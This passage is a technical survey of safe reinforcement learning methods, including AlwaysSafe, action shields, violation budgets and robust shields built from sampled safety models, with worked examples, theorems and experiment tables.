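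With p between 0.8 and 1, the worst case for the concrete policy is p = 1. Its cost is then 0.125, which exceeds the limit of 0.1, so the policy fails the test. More data don't help, because the optimistic program always sets the probability of a to 0.1 divided by the lowest plausible p, and the test multiplies this by the highest plausible p. The result exceeds 0.1 unless the lowest and highest values are equal, and no finite amount of data can make them equal. Simão and colleagues warn of this problem whenever the best policy's cost is close to the limit, which is common because reward and safety usually compete.

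The tightening variant replaces the limit c with βc, starting at β = 1. If the concrete policy fails the test, the algorithm lowers β and solves the program again:

β ← β − α (worst-case cost − c) / c,

where α is a step size. In the running example with α = 0.5, the worst-case cost falls from 0.125 to 0.109 and then 0.104, while β falls from 1 to 0.875 and then 0.828. They approach 0.1 and 0.8 but never quite reach them, so the program needs a small numerical tolerance or a larger step. With α = 1, the second attempt passes, at β = 0.75. If β becomes so low that no policy can meet the tightened limit, the algorithm returns the abstract policy.

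At β = 0.8, the policy takes action a with probability 0.1 in state s10 and never takes it in s11. The policy is safe for every p up to 1 and earns a reward of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19.

| Policy when the data allow p from 0.8 to 1 | Probability of a in s10 | Probability of a in s11 | True expected cost | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Concrete, untested | 0.125 | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
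| Switching | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Tightening | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Best safe policy | 1/9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

As the data narrow the range for p, the tightening variant gets closer to the best safe policy. With p between 0.89 and 0.91, it can take action a in state s10 with probability 0.1/0.91 and earns about 0.199.

### What the theorems prove

The first theorem shows that the abstract policy's expected cost in the concrete environment is at most c if the safety model is exact and the abstraction is cost-model-irrelevant. This holds because the program limits the policy's expected cost in the safety model to c, and the abstraction preserves expected cost. The theorem also includes the assumption that Ξ contains the true transition probabilities. The cost bound doesn't depend on this assumption, but without it the program might have no solution.

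The second theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy AlwaysSafe runs throughout training has an expected cost of at most c, whether the learner uses the abstract policy, switching or tightening. If Ξ contains the true environment, a policy's true cost cannot exceed its worst-case cost over Ξ, and a concrete policy passes the test only if that worst-case cost is within the limit. When no concrete policy passes, the learner runs the abstract policy, which meets the limit by the first theorem.

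Neither theorem shows that the learner learns a good policy. Simão and colleagues only conjecture that the untested concrete policy has bounded regret, meaning that the total reward it loses compared with the best safe policy is bounded. Their claim that AlwaysSafe eventually reaches the optimal policy is based on experiments with the tightening variant.

The guarantee also limits expected cost, not the cost of each episode, so in the running example 5,000 training episodes "without violations" could include about 500 with a cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy run during training has an expected cost within the limit, but notes that single episodes can exceed it.

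### Three experiments

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithms on three small problems.

| Problem | States | Steps per episode | Episodes | Cost limit | What the safety model drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple CMDP | 3 | 6 | 100 | 3 | everything |
| Factored CMDP (the running example) | 6 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.1 | the second digit |
| Cliff grid, 4 × 6 | 24 | 15 | 5,000 | 2 | nothing |

They ran each algorithm 100 times and set α to 0.5 for tightening. They also evaluated the untested concrete policy and a switching variant that computes its policies for 90% of the cost limit.

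In the simple CMDP, only moving has a cost. Each move earns a reward equal to the number of the current state, and staying earns nothing. OptCMDP earned more than the best safe policy by exceeding the cost limit. All the AlwaysSafe variants stayed within the limit, but only the tightening variant reached the best safe reward. Both switching variants kept using the abstract policy. The untested concrete policy also reached the best safe reward without exceeding the limit, although no theorem guarantees that it will.

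It did exceed the limit in the factored CMDP, as the calculation above predicts. The ordinary switching variant never left the abstract policy there. The variant with 90% of the limit switched to the concrete policy after about 500 episodes. It passes the test once the highest plausible p is at most 1.11 times the lowest. It still fell short of the best reward because the reduction in its limit is permanent, and even with perfect knowledge of p it would earn only 0.19. Tightening was again the only variant to reach the best reward safely.

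In the cliff grid, an agent walks from one bottom corner to the other and loses 1 for each move. If it falls off the cliff between them, it loses 100 and returns to the start. Simão and colleagues set a cost of 2 for each square next to the cliff and 1 for each square one row further away. A nine-move route along that row has a cost of 4, and an eleven-move route along the top has no cost. The best safe policy picks each route half the time, which gives an expected cost of 2 and an expected reward of −10.

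OptCMDP exceeded the cost limit for hundreds of episodes in the grid, while AlwaysSafe stayed within it and lost less reward during training. Simão and colleagues conclude that a cost limit can speed up learning when safety and reward favour the same behaviour, as they do here in staying away from the cliff. That explanation is plausible, but the safety model omits nothing in this problem, so AlwaysSafe started with every transition probability in the grid, while OptCMDP had to learn them all. Knowing these probabilities in advance could account for much of the difference.

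### Confidence intervals set by hand

Simão and colleagues used narrower margins in these experiments than in the proof, partly because rewards in the cliff grid vary so much in size, and they state that the narrower margins do not depend on δ. For a transition probability, the margin is one standard error of the estimate plus 1/n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state. For a probability of 0.9 and n = 100, the margin is 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04.

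As n grows, the margin approaches one standard error, and an estimate falls within one standard error of the truth only about two times in three, which is not often enough for a safety guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard way to get a valid interval, requires about 1,150 observations for a margin of 0.04 with 95% confidence. That interval covers only one probability at one moment, but the theorem requires the intervals for all the probabilities to hold throughout training.

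The abstract policy keeps its guarantee, because its cost doesn't depend on Ξ. The second theorem doesn't apply to the switching and tightening runs, because nobody has shown that the narrower Ξ contains the truth with a stated probability. With valid margins, the tightening variant would need considerably more data to reach the best reward, and these runs can't show how much more.

Small violations wouldn't show in the published plots either. The plots show the average over 100 runs, so one run can be over the limit while the average is under it. The researchers estimated each policy's cost from 1,000 simulated episodes, which gives a standard error of about 0.0095 when the true cost is 0.1. If the upper end of the learner's interval were 0.89 instead of 0.9, tightening would produce a policy with a cost of 0.101, and that excess would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Violations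 of this size matter little in practice, but "no violations" in these experiments means none large enough to show in an average.

### Size and the need for an exact safety model

The linear program has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. With four possible moves, the cliff grid needs 24 × 4 × 24 × 15 = 34,560 variables. The robot arm with 15 million states would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ if it had ten actions and a hundred steps per episode. Its 60-state safety model would add only 60,000 occupancies. A small safety model therefore makes the cost constraint easy to write down, but the program still has to cover the whole concrete environment. Efroni and colleagues have a version of OptCMDP that needs only one variable per state, action and step, but the arm would still need 15 billion.

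AlwaysSafe also cannot detect a mistake in the safety model. Suppose the model lists the cost of action b as 0, but the true cost is 0.05. The abstract policy then has a true expected cost of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The learner observes the true costs in every episode, but the program uses only the costs in the safety model. An engineer could add a separate check that compares the observed costs with the model's and stops training if they differ. Simão and colleagues leave approximate safety models to future work, and learning the model from samples introduces other sources of error.

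### Starting from a safe policy instead

In the first episode a learner has no data, so without prior knowledge it may break the limit. AlwaysSafe gets this knowledge from the safety model. Much of the recent research on learning without violations assumes instead that the learner is given one safe policy. Such a policy is often easier to provide, since a factory may already have a cautious controller, but it is less informative. If the policy always takes b, the learner can't learn anything about a from it, whereas with the safety model it can work out from the start that taking a one time in ten is within the limit.

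*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) assumes a given safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin ξ. In the running example, always taking b has an expected cost of 0, so ξ is 0.1. The algorithm runs this policy until it has enough data to show that other policies are safe. It then chooses among those using high estimates of both reward and cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy is proportional to 1/ξ², so halving the margin quadruples the bound.

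Their method also avoids the linear program. It assumes that the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of d known features, so its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. The reward guarantee is much weaker than the safety guarantee. The bound on lost reward grows as √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten features, ten steps and ξ = 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until about 10¹¹ episodes. The algorithm may learn much faster than the theorem guarantees.

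*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) lets the learner switch to a known safe policy in the middle of an episode. The learner tracks the cost so far and uses a learned model to estimate the remaining cost pessimistically. It switches when the total nears the budget. The theorem guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, every training episode stays within the budget. The learner can still try riskier behaviour in episodes simulated with its learned model. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles several rewards. If the costs are unknown, its algorithm runs a safe policy while estimating them, and its later exploration policies are also safe with high probability.

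### Allowing some violations during training

Other recent work drops the requirement that every training policy be safe. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) use "strict feasibility" to mean that the final policy has no violation. Earlier policies may exceed the limit, and in the paper's measure of violation, episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. Their bound on the number of episodes needed is H²/ζ² times larger than the bound when the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, where ζ is the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the limit. In the running example, H is 2 and ζ is 0.1, so the factor is 400, ignoring constants and logarithms.

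*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a safe policy exists but doesn't require a known one or a safety model. Its limit applies to the average cost of each action when it is taken, so low-cost steps can't offset a high-cost one. In the running example, a limit of 0.1 per step would forbid action a, and the best reward would be 0.1. The learner still has to find this out by trying actions. Zuo and colleagues bound the total excess during training at roughly H√(SAK) for large K, with S states and A actions.

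Safety guarantees during the training of large neural-network policies usually depend on assumptions that are hard to check. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves safety during learning under regularity assumptions on the dynamics and constraints, using a learned model with uncertainty estimates. It also gives a practical version for control from images, supported by benchmark results. *SHAPO* (2026) describes the more common approach, which tries to keep the total cost incurred during training low but starts from a random policy that can break the cost limit in the first episode.

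## Restricting actions with a shield built on the safety model

AlwaysSafe tests a whole policy before each episode. A shield instead checks each of the policy's actions during the episode, as Hunt and colleagues' monitor does, so it can restrict the actions of a neural network that is too large for a linear program.

### Staying where safety is still possible

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield from a safety model that lists which states can follow each action, but not how likely they are. The computation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst next state:

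1. Start with all the states that don't violate the safety requirement.
2. Remove every state in which each action can lead outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

From any state in the final set, W, at least one action is certain to lead to a state in W. The shield allows an action only if every state it can lead to is in W.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner's task is to save heating energy without being given the relationship between energy use and water level.

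Suppose the valve opens at 94 litres. Over the next three seconds the level could reach 96, 98 and then 100 litres, which counts as an overflow. The first round removes the state with 98 litres and one more second of compulsory filling, because it can lead to an overflow whatever the controller does. The second round removes the state with 96 litres and two more seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres can therefore lead outside W, so the shield blocks it. The valve may open at 93 litres at most. It may not close below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

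Each state here includes the time since the last switch as well as the water level. Adding a timer or a counter turns a rule about sequences of states into a rule about avoiding certain states, so the same computation handles both kinds of rule. The model doesn't include the heater.

### Why the shield covers every policy

If the system is in W, every action the shield allows leads to another state in W, so the system never leaves W. This argument doesn't depend on how the policy chose the action, so the policy may be random or half-trained. As with Hunt and colleagues' monitor, the policy may also use features that the safety model drops, because the guarantee holds in each concrete state separately.

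The classical shield also requires less of the safety model. The transition probabilities can be wrong or missing, as long as the model includes every transition that can happen. Extra transitions only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsafe. For example, if a faulty pump could deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. For every blocked action, there is an environment consistent with the safety model in which taking that action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the policy does next.

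The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions, or it can let the policy choose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. Replacement works even with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. But if a learner trains with replacement and credits a blocked action with the reward of the action that replaced it, the final policy may keep proposing the blocked action. Penalising blocked actions makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, and the certificate covers only the combination of policy and shield.

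If every action carries some risk of a violation, however, the computation removes every state and leaves the shield no action to allow. In the running example, if action a counts as a violation, the classical shield always blocks it and the best reward is 0.1.

### Limiting how much an action raises the risk

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow some risk. For each action a in state s, they compute r(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state after taking a. This assumes that every later action is the safest one available. Let r*(s) be the smallest of these values in s. The shield allows a if

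δ × r(s, a) ≤ r*(s),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks any action that more than doubles the risk. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At least one action always passes, so the policy never gets stuck. But if the safest action carries no risk, r*(s) is 0 and the rule blocks every risky action for any δ above 0.

They tested the shield on the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The dots affect only the score, so the safety model omits them. For one maze, this reduces the number of states from about 10⁵⁰ to 10¹². That is still too many to analyse together, so the method looks only ten steps ahead and analyses the surroundings of each state separately. The table gives the share of games won over 300 training games.

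| Maze size | Ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The shield helps a great deal with one or two ghosts, but less with three or four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead isn't enough to keep that many ghosts from surrounding the player. Another likely reason is that they compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results. This can underestimate the risk, because the safest way past one ghost may lead straight to another.

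A more basic problem is that r(s, a) is calculated as if the policy will take the safest actions from then on, but the shield doesn't force it to. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still cause a violation with high probability.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in a row. In each of the first two, a careful action always leads to the next state, while a hasty action fails with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the next state. In the third state, the only action fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 0.2.

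A policy that always takes the careful action fails with probability 0.1. One hasty action raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than double and within the limit. With δ = 0.5, the shield therefore allows the hasty action in both states. A policy that takes it both times fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, well over the limit. With ten such choices instead of two, a policy that always took the hasty action would fail with probability 0.69, and the shield would still allow it every time.

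### Why no shield is both safe and maximally permissive

In this example, a shield could stay within the limit by allowing a hasty second action only after a careful first one. That requires a memory of the policy's past actions. Heck and colleagues prove that even a perfect memory isn't enough in general.

In Heck and colleagues' framework, a shield receives the policy's proposed action probabilities for the current step and the history of the episode, including the probabilities with which the policy chose its earlier actions. It returns the probabilities to use. A shield is safe if it turns every policy into one that meets the limit, and maximally permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the limit. With a limit of 0, the classical shield is both. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, they construct an environment in which no shield can be both.

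In the environment for a limit of 0.5, each episode enters a left room or a right room with equal probability. In either room, a risky action always causes a violation and a safe action never does.

Suppose some shield is both safe and maximally permissive, and we apply it to a policy that takes the risky action in both rooms. This policy causes a violation with probability 1, so the shield must change the policy's action in at least one room, say the left.

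A second policy takes the risky action in the left room and the safe action in the right. This policy causes a violation with probability 0.5, so the shield must leave it unchanged. But once an episode has entered the left room, the two policies have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield must treat them the same way. It therefore changes the second policy too, which is a contradiction. If the shield changes the first policy in the right room instead, the same argument works with the rooms swapped.

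The argument extends to other limits if we add a first step. For a limit of 0.1, this step can end the episode safely with probability 0.8 and lead to the rooms with probability 0.2. A policy then meets the limit exactly when its violation probability inside the rooms is at most 0.5.

A limit on the probability of a violation applies to all the paths an episode might take, but the shield observes only one. When the agent is in the left room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the right room. The running example has the same problem. A policy that always takes a in s11 and never in s10 has a violation probability of 0.1, as does one that takes a in s10 with probability 1/9 and never in s11. A shield that allows both must also allow a policy that always takes a in s11 and takes it in s10 with probability 1/9, which has a violation probability of 0.2.

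### Making assumptions about the other paths

One way around this is Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield, which assumes that the policy acts as safely as possible on all the paths the shield can't observe. At each step, the shield calculates how much the policy's choice raises the lowest achievable probability of a violation, and multiplies this by the probability of having reached that point. It allows choices as long as the total of these products doesn't exceed the limit minus the lowest violation probability achievable from the start.

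A pessimistic shield assumes the worst on the other paths. It adds up how much safer the policy has been than the most dangerous possible policy, and allows a risky choice only if this total is enough to guarantee that the limit is met, whatever happens on those paths.

In the example with hasty and careful actions, a policy chooses each action with probability 0.5 in the first state. The safest policy fails with probability 0.1, so the optimistic shield can allow an extra risk of 0.1. The policy's choice adds only 0.045, so this shield allows it. The most dangerous policy fails with probability 0.271, and the pessimistic shield requires that risk to fall by 0.071. The policy's choice reduces it by only 0.0405, so this shield blocks the choice.

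The optimistic shield never changes a policy that meets the limit, but it can allow policies that don't. In the two rooms, it allows the risky action on both sides. The pessimistic shield is always safe, but it blocks the risky action on both sides, even though a policy could take it on one side and still meet the limit.

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the risky action with probability up to 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, for a total of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Another allows it with probability up to 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The shield has to fix this split without information about which room offers more reward.

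Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof doesn't show how to compute one. Instead, they build shields from a log of the agent's behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through the logged choices in order, adding each one if the most dangerous policy the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because adding an early choice of little value can mean that adding a later, more useful one would exceed the limit.

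The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. Suppose it were updated during an episode in the two rooms. Starting from the same shield, an episode that entered the left room would add the risky action there, and one that entered the right room would add it there instead. Every shield used would be safe by itself, but the policy could take the risky action in whichever room it entered, so the violation probability would be 1.

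They compared these shields on four simulated tasks, using agents trained for reward alone, agents trained to be cautious, and agents that act at random. The table gives results for the agents trained for reward alone at selected limits. Each entry gives the violation probability, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The "added-risk" shield is a version of the rule by Jansen and colleagues that limits the amount by which risk increases, not the factor by which it increases.

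| Task and limit | No shield | Classical | Added-risk | Built from a log | Built from a log, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 (2%) | 0 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) | 0 (2%) |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 (77%) | 0.479 (100%) | 0.050 (85%) | 0.044 (84%) |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 (21%) | 0.240 (100%) | 0.200 (66%) | 0.054 (24%) |
| Larger drone delivery, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 (16%) | 0.139 (92%) | 0.200 (74%) | 0 (16%) |

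The added-risk shield often blocked either nothing or as much as the classical shield. But in the larger drone task, it met the limit and allowed more actions than the shield built from a log, so a shield without a guarantee can still meet the limit. The original rule with a factor was no better than the classical shield, because complete safety was possible in every task. The pessimistic shield was also too conservative to be very useful, and the optimistic one had no advantage over the added-risk shield.

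A safe shield can also unnecessarily restrict an agent that already meets the safety limit. In the smaller drone task, the cautious agent had a violation probability of 0.014, below the limit of 0.2, but the shield built from a log still blocked about 14% of its actions. Computing time was not a serious obstacle. Even the slowest shield, which updates itself between episodes, handled about 700 decisions per second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield in the same task.

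All these shields require the transition probabilities of the whole environment. Heck and colleagues leave shields for a smaller safety model to future work.

### Giving the policy a violation budget

Another approach has the policy declare how much risk it will take on each path before chance decides which path the episode follows. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) does this by adding a number q, the violation budget, to every state. The budget is the probability of a violation that the shield still permits from that point on, and it equals the limit at the start of an episode.

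In state s with budget q, the policy chooses a probability x(a) for each action and a budget v(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield accepts these choices if

Σ x(a) P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ q and v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′,

where the sum runs over all actions and next states, and β(s′) is an upper bound on the lowest violation probability achievable from s′. The first condition keeps the average of the next budgets within the current one. The second prevents the policy from assigning a state a budget that no behaviour could meet.

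In the two-room example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. It can give the left room 0.3 and the right room 0.7, or 1 and 0, or any other pair whose average is at most 0.5. Once in a room, it can take the risky action with a probability up to that room's budget. To always take the risky action in both rooms, the policy would have to give each a budget of 1, and the shield rejects that allocation before the episode enters either room.

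The guarantee follows from a short proof. Let F_n(s, q) be the highest probability of a violation within n steps from state s with budget q, over all choices the shield accepts. In a bad state, β is 1, so the budget must be 1 and F_n(s, q) ≤ q. In any other state, F₀(s, q) = 0 ≤ q. Now suppose that F_n never exceeds the budget. Then for any accepted choice, the probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is at most

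Σ x(a) P(s′ | s, a) F_n(s′, v(s′)) ≤ Σ x(a) P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ q.

The bound therefore holds for any number of steps. It also holds from every state along the way, with that state's own budget.

The shield allows every safe policy if β is exact and the model includes the whole environment. A safe policy can set the budget for each possible next state to its own violation probability from that state. These budgets average to exactly the violation probability from the current state, so the shield accepts them. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because it concerns shields that receive only the history and the current choice. Through the budgets, this shield also receives a commitment about the paths that the episode doesn't take. An existing policy that outputs only actions must be extended or retrained to choose budgets before it can use this shield.

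### Computing the bounds and training under them

Value iteration is the usual way to compute the lowest violation probabilities. It starts with 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, then repeatedly updates each state's value from those of its successors. The values rise towards the correct ones, so stopping early gives numbers that are too low. A policy could then have a budget of 0.01 in a state where the lowest achievable risk is 0.02, and no choice there would satisfy the conditions. *Probabilistic Shielding* therefore uses interval iteration, a variant that also computes upper bounds. For every state, β must be at least the average of its successors' values under some action. The policy can then always take this action and give each successor its minimum budget.

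Upper bounds that are slightly too high keep the policy safe but lower its reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound this loss in their 2026 paper on robust shielding. Suppose the model drops no features, the total reward is always between −1 and 1, the largest error in β is 0.001, and β at the start is 0.04 below the limit. Allowing for the error then reduces the reward by at most 2 × 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.04), or about 0.05.

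A neural network also needs a convenient way to output valid choices. Once the policy has chosen the next budgets, the first condition is a single linear inequality in the action probabilities. Each extreme point of the set of allowed distributions therefore mixes at most two actions. In most cases, the network can output a first and a second choice of action, and the shield gives the first choice as much probability as the budget permits.

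The 2025 experiments combined this shield with PPO and compared it with plain PPO, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that adjusts a penalty for constraint violations. The six tasks were a data-streaming problem, four grids with bombs or lava, and a version of PAC-MAN with one ghost. The limits on the violation probability ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. For PAC-MAN, the safety model kept the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but dropped the coins, which left more than 100,000 states.

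The shielded learner met the limit throughout training in all six tasks. It earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the four grids, though it usually learned a little more slowly than plain PPO. The delay was larger in the two lava tasks, where the direct route is too dangerous and the learner has to find a detour. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a high-reward policy in every task.

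The comparison is uneven because the shield started with the exact safety model, while the other two methods had to learn about danger from experience. It shows how useful a correct safety model is, but not whether budgets make better use of that model than the shields described above, which these experiments don't include.

### Budgets on merged states

If action a counts as a violation in the running example and the limit is 0.1, the policy starts with a budget of 0.1. In the safety model, the first step always leads to s1, which merges s10 and s11, so the policy can give s1 a budget of at most 0.1. It can therefore take a with probability at most 0.1 in each of s10 and s11.

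Let x and y be the probabilities of taking a in s10 and s11. The probability of a violation is px + (1 − p)y. Neither x nor y can exceed 0.1, so it is at most 0.1 for every p. The best policy under the shield takes a with probability 0.1 in s10 and never in s11. This policy earns 0.19 when p = 0.9, and AlwaysSafe's tightening variant can reach it too. AlwaysSafe's return then approaches 0.2 as it learns p, while the return under this shield stays at 0.19.

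If the model included the concrete states and p = 0.9, the policy could give s10 a budget of 1/9 and s11 a budget of 0. These average to 0.1, and the policy could earn the full 0.2. The next table compares this with the other shields on the same example.

| Shield | Needs to know p | Highest violation probability allowed | Best reward at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | no | 0 | 0.1 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 0 | 0.1 |
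| Optimistic | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Saturated | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the split |
| Budgets on the concrete states | yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Budgets on the safety model | no | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that a budget shield built on a finite safety model is sound in general, meaning that every policy acting through it meets the limit in the concrete environment. As in the example, when an abstraction passes the merging test, every concrete state in a group has the same probabilities of reaching each group, so the proof for budgets works for each concrete state separately. The policy can choose different actions and budgets in different states of a group, but each choice obeys the same bound, and so does any weighted average of them.

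The shield is guaranteed to be optimal only under an extra condition, which the paper calls conditional determinism. Every history of safety-model states and actions must be compatible with at most one history in the concrete environment. In the running example, the history "start, any action, s1" is compatible with both s10 and s11, so the condition fails. The policy that earns 0.2 is safe only if p is at most 0.9, so a shield built without knowing p must either block that policy or be unsound.

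The lost reward in this example is 0.1 × (1 − p) for any p of at least 0.1, so it can exceed 0.01. If s10 occurs only one time in ten, the best safe policy always takes a there and earns 1, but the shield still limits a to one time in ten and allows a reward of only 0.91. The unused budget in s11 is wasted because the safety model has no separate state to move it from.

The condition can hold even when the safety model drops features that matter for reward. In the PAC-MAN task, every position starts with a coin, which the player collects by visiting that position. The player's past positions determine which coins remain, so dropping the coins from the model doesn't reduce the reward. The condition fails if the robot arm's target moves at random, because the target's location can't be inferred from the motor's history. The policy then can't save its heat budget for the most valuable targets,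 but the limit on overheating still holds.

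## Estimating the safety model from data

A budget shield needs the safety model's exact transition probabilities, which engineers seldom have. They may know that a stopped fan lets the motor overheat without knowing whether the fan stops once in fifty steps or once in five hundred. They can estimate the probabilities from observed frequencies, but these estimates contain sampling error, and a shield that ignores this error can allow more violations than its limit.

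### From samples to a shield

In *Robust Shielding*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each unknown probability with an interval, then build a shield that is safe for every value in the intervals. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample every action in every state of the safety model and count the next states.
2. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each transition.
3. Combine the intervals into a robust MDP, which is an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities, judged by the worst member of the set.
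4. For each state, compute an upper bound β on the lowest violation probability the policy can achieve in the worst case.
5. Train the policy under a budget shield that uses these worst-case values.

A Clopper–Pearson interval excludes only the probabilities that would make the observed count too unlikely. With an error probability of τ, its upper end is the value at which a count this low would occur with probability τ/2. If a transition never occurs in N samples, the upper end u therefore satisfies (1 − u)^N = τ/2, so

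u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/N).

Each transition's interval misses the true value with probability at most τ. If the model has ψ transitions, the probability that at least one interval misses is at most ψτ. Setting τ = 0.05/ψ therefore gives an overall confidence of at least 95%.

As an example of the fourth step, suppose that running a motor leaves it cool, hot or damaged, and that the lowest achievable violation probabilities from these states are 0, 0.2 and 1. The data give intervals for the probability of reaching each state: 0.65 to 0.75 for cool, 0.25 to 0.35 for hot and 0 to 0.01 for damaged. The worst-case calculation starts with the lower end of each interval, then adds as much of the remaining 0.1 as possible to the most dangerous states. The resulting probabilities are 0.65 for cool, 0.34 for hot and 0.01 for damaged, so the risk is 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.078. Point estimates of 0.7 for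 cool, 0.3 for hot and 0 for damaged would give 0.06.

The algorithm repeats this calculation for every state and action until the values stop changing. The worst-case probabilities may differ each time the environment returns to a state, although the real probabilities are fixed. This can make the shield stricter than necessary, but never less safe.

### What the confidence level covers

Under the soundness theorem, every policy that acts through the shield meets the limit in the concrete environment if the robust MDP contains the safety model's true transition probabilities and β at the start is within the limit. This is because the shield allows for every model in the set, including the true one. The guarantee applies during and after training, with the same confidence as the intervals.

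The confidence level and the violation limit are separate probabilities. With 95% confidence and a limit of 0.01, up to one dataset in twenty may produce a shield with no valid guarantee, and collecting more episodes under that shield doesn't fix it. Before anyone collects the data, the probability of a violation in a given later episode is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Lowering the limit alone can't bring this bound below 0.05, so a strict limit also needs a suitably high confidence level.

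The theorem also requires an abstraction that passes the merging test. If the engineers leave the filter out of the abstraction and sample 20,000 machines from the earlier fleet, their interval for the fan is about 0.039 to 0.050 at τ = 0.0001. This interval contains neither true value, 0.02 or 0.5, and more data would only narrow it around the fleet's average.

### How many samples it takes

For example, a safety model with 500 transitions and an overall confidence of 95% has τ = 0.0001. One action might cause a failure, but no failure has occurred in N samples. The table gives the upper bound on the probability of failure from taking the action once and from taking it 100 times in an episode.

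| Samples without a failure | Bound for one use | Bound for 100 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0099 | 63% |
| 20,000 | 0.0005 | 5% |

With a thousand clean samples, the engineers still can't rule out that most 100-step episodes end in failure. They would need about 98,500 clean samples of this one action to bring the bound for 100 uses down to 1%.

Long episodes are the main reason so many samples are required. The number of transitions and the confidence level matter much less, because the bound depends on τ only through its logarithm. A model with 50,000 transitions instead of 500 needs about 46% more samples of each action to get the same bound. Raising the overall confidence from 95% to 99.99% in the 500-transition model takes about 63% more samples, a modest increase for a certificate that is 500 times less likely to rest on a bad dataset.

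The same calculation works in the running example. Suppose any cost counts as a violation and the engineers don't know that action b is harmless. Each of the two actions in s1 may or may not cause a violation, which makes four uncertain transitions, so τ is 0.0125. If b's failure probability is at most u, the shield allows a with probability x as long as x + (1 − x)u ≤ 0.1.

| Clean samples of b | Upper bound u | Highest allowed probability of a | Best reward at p = 0.9 |
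|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.398 | no shield possible | – |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.148 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.186 |
| 20,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0998 | 0.190 |

With ten samples, even always taking b might break the limit, so the engineers can't build a shield. They need at least 49 samples. As they collect more, the reward approaches the 0.19 that a budget shield on the exact safety model allows.

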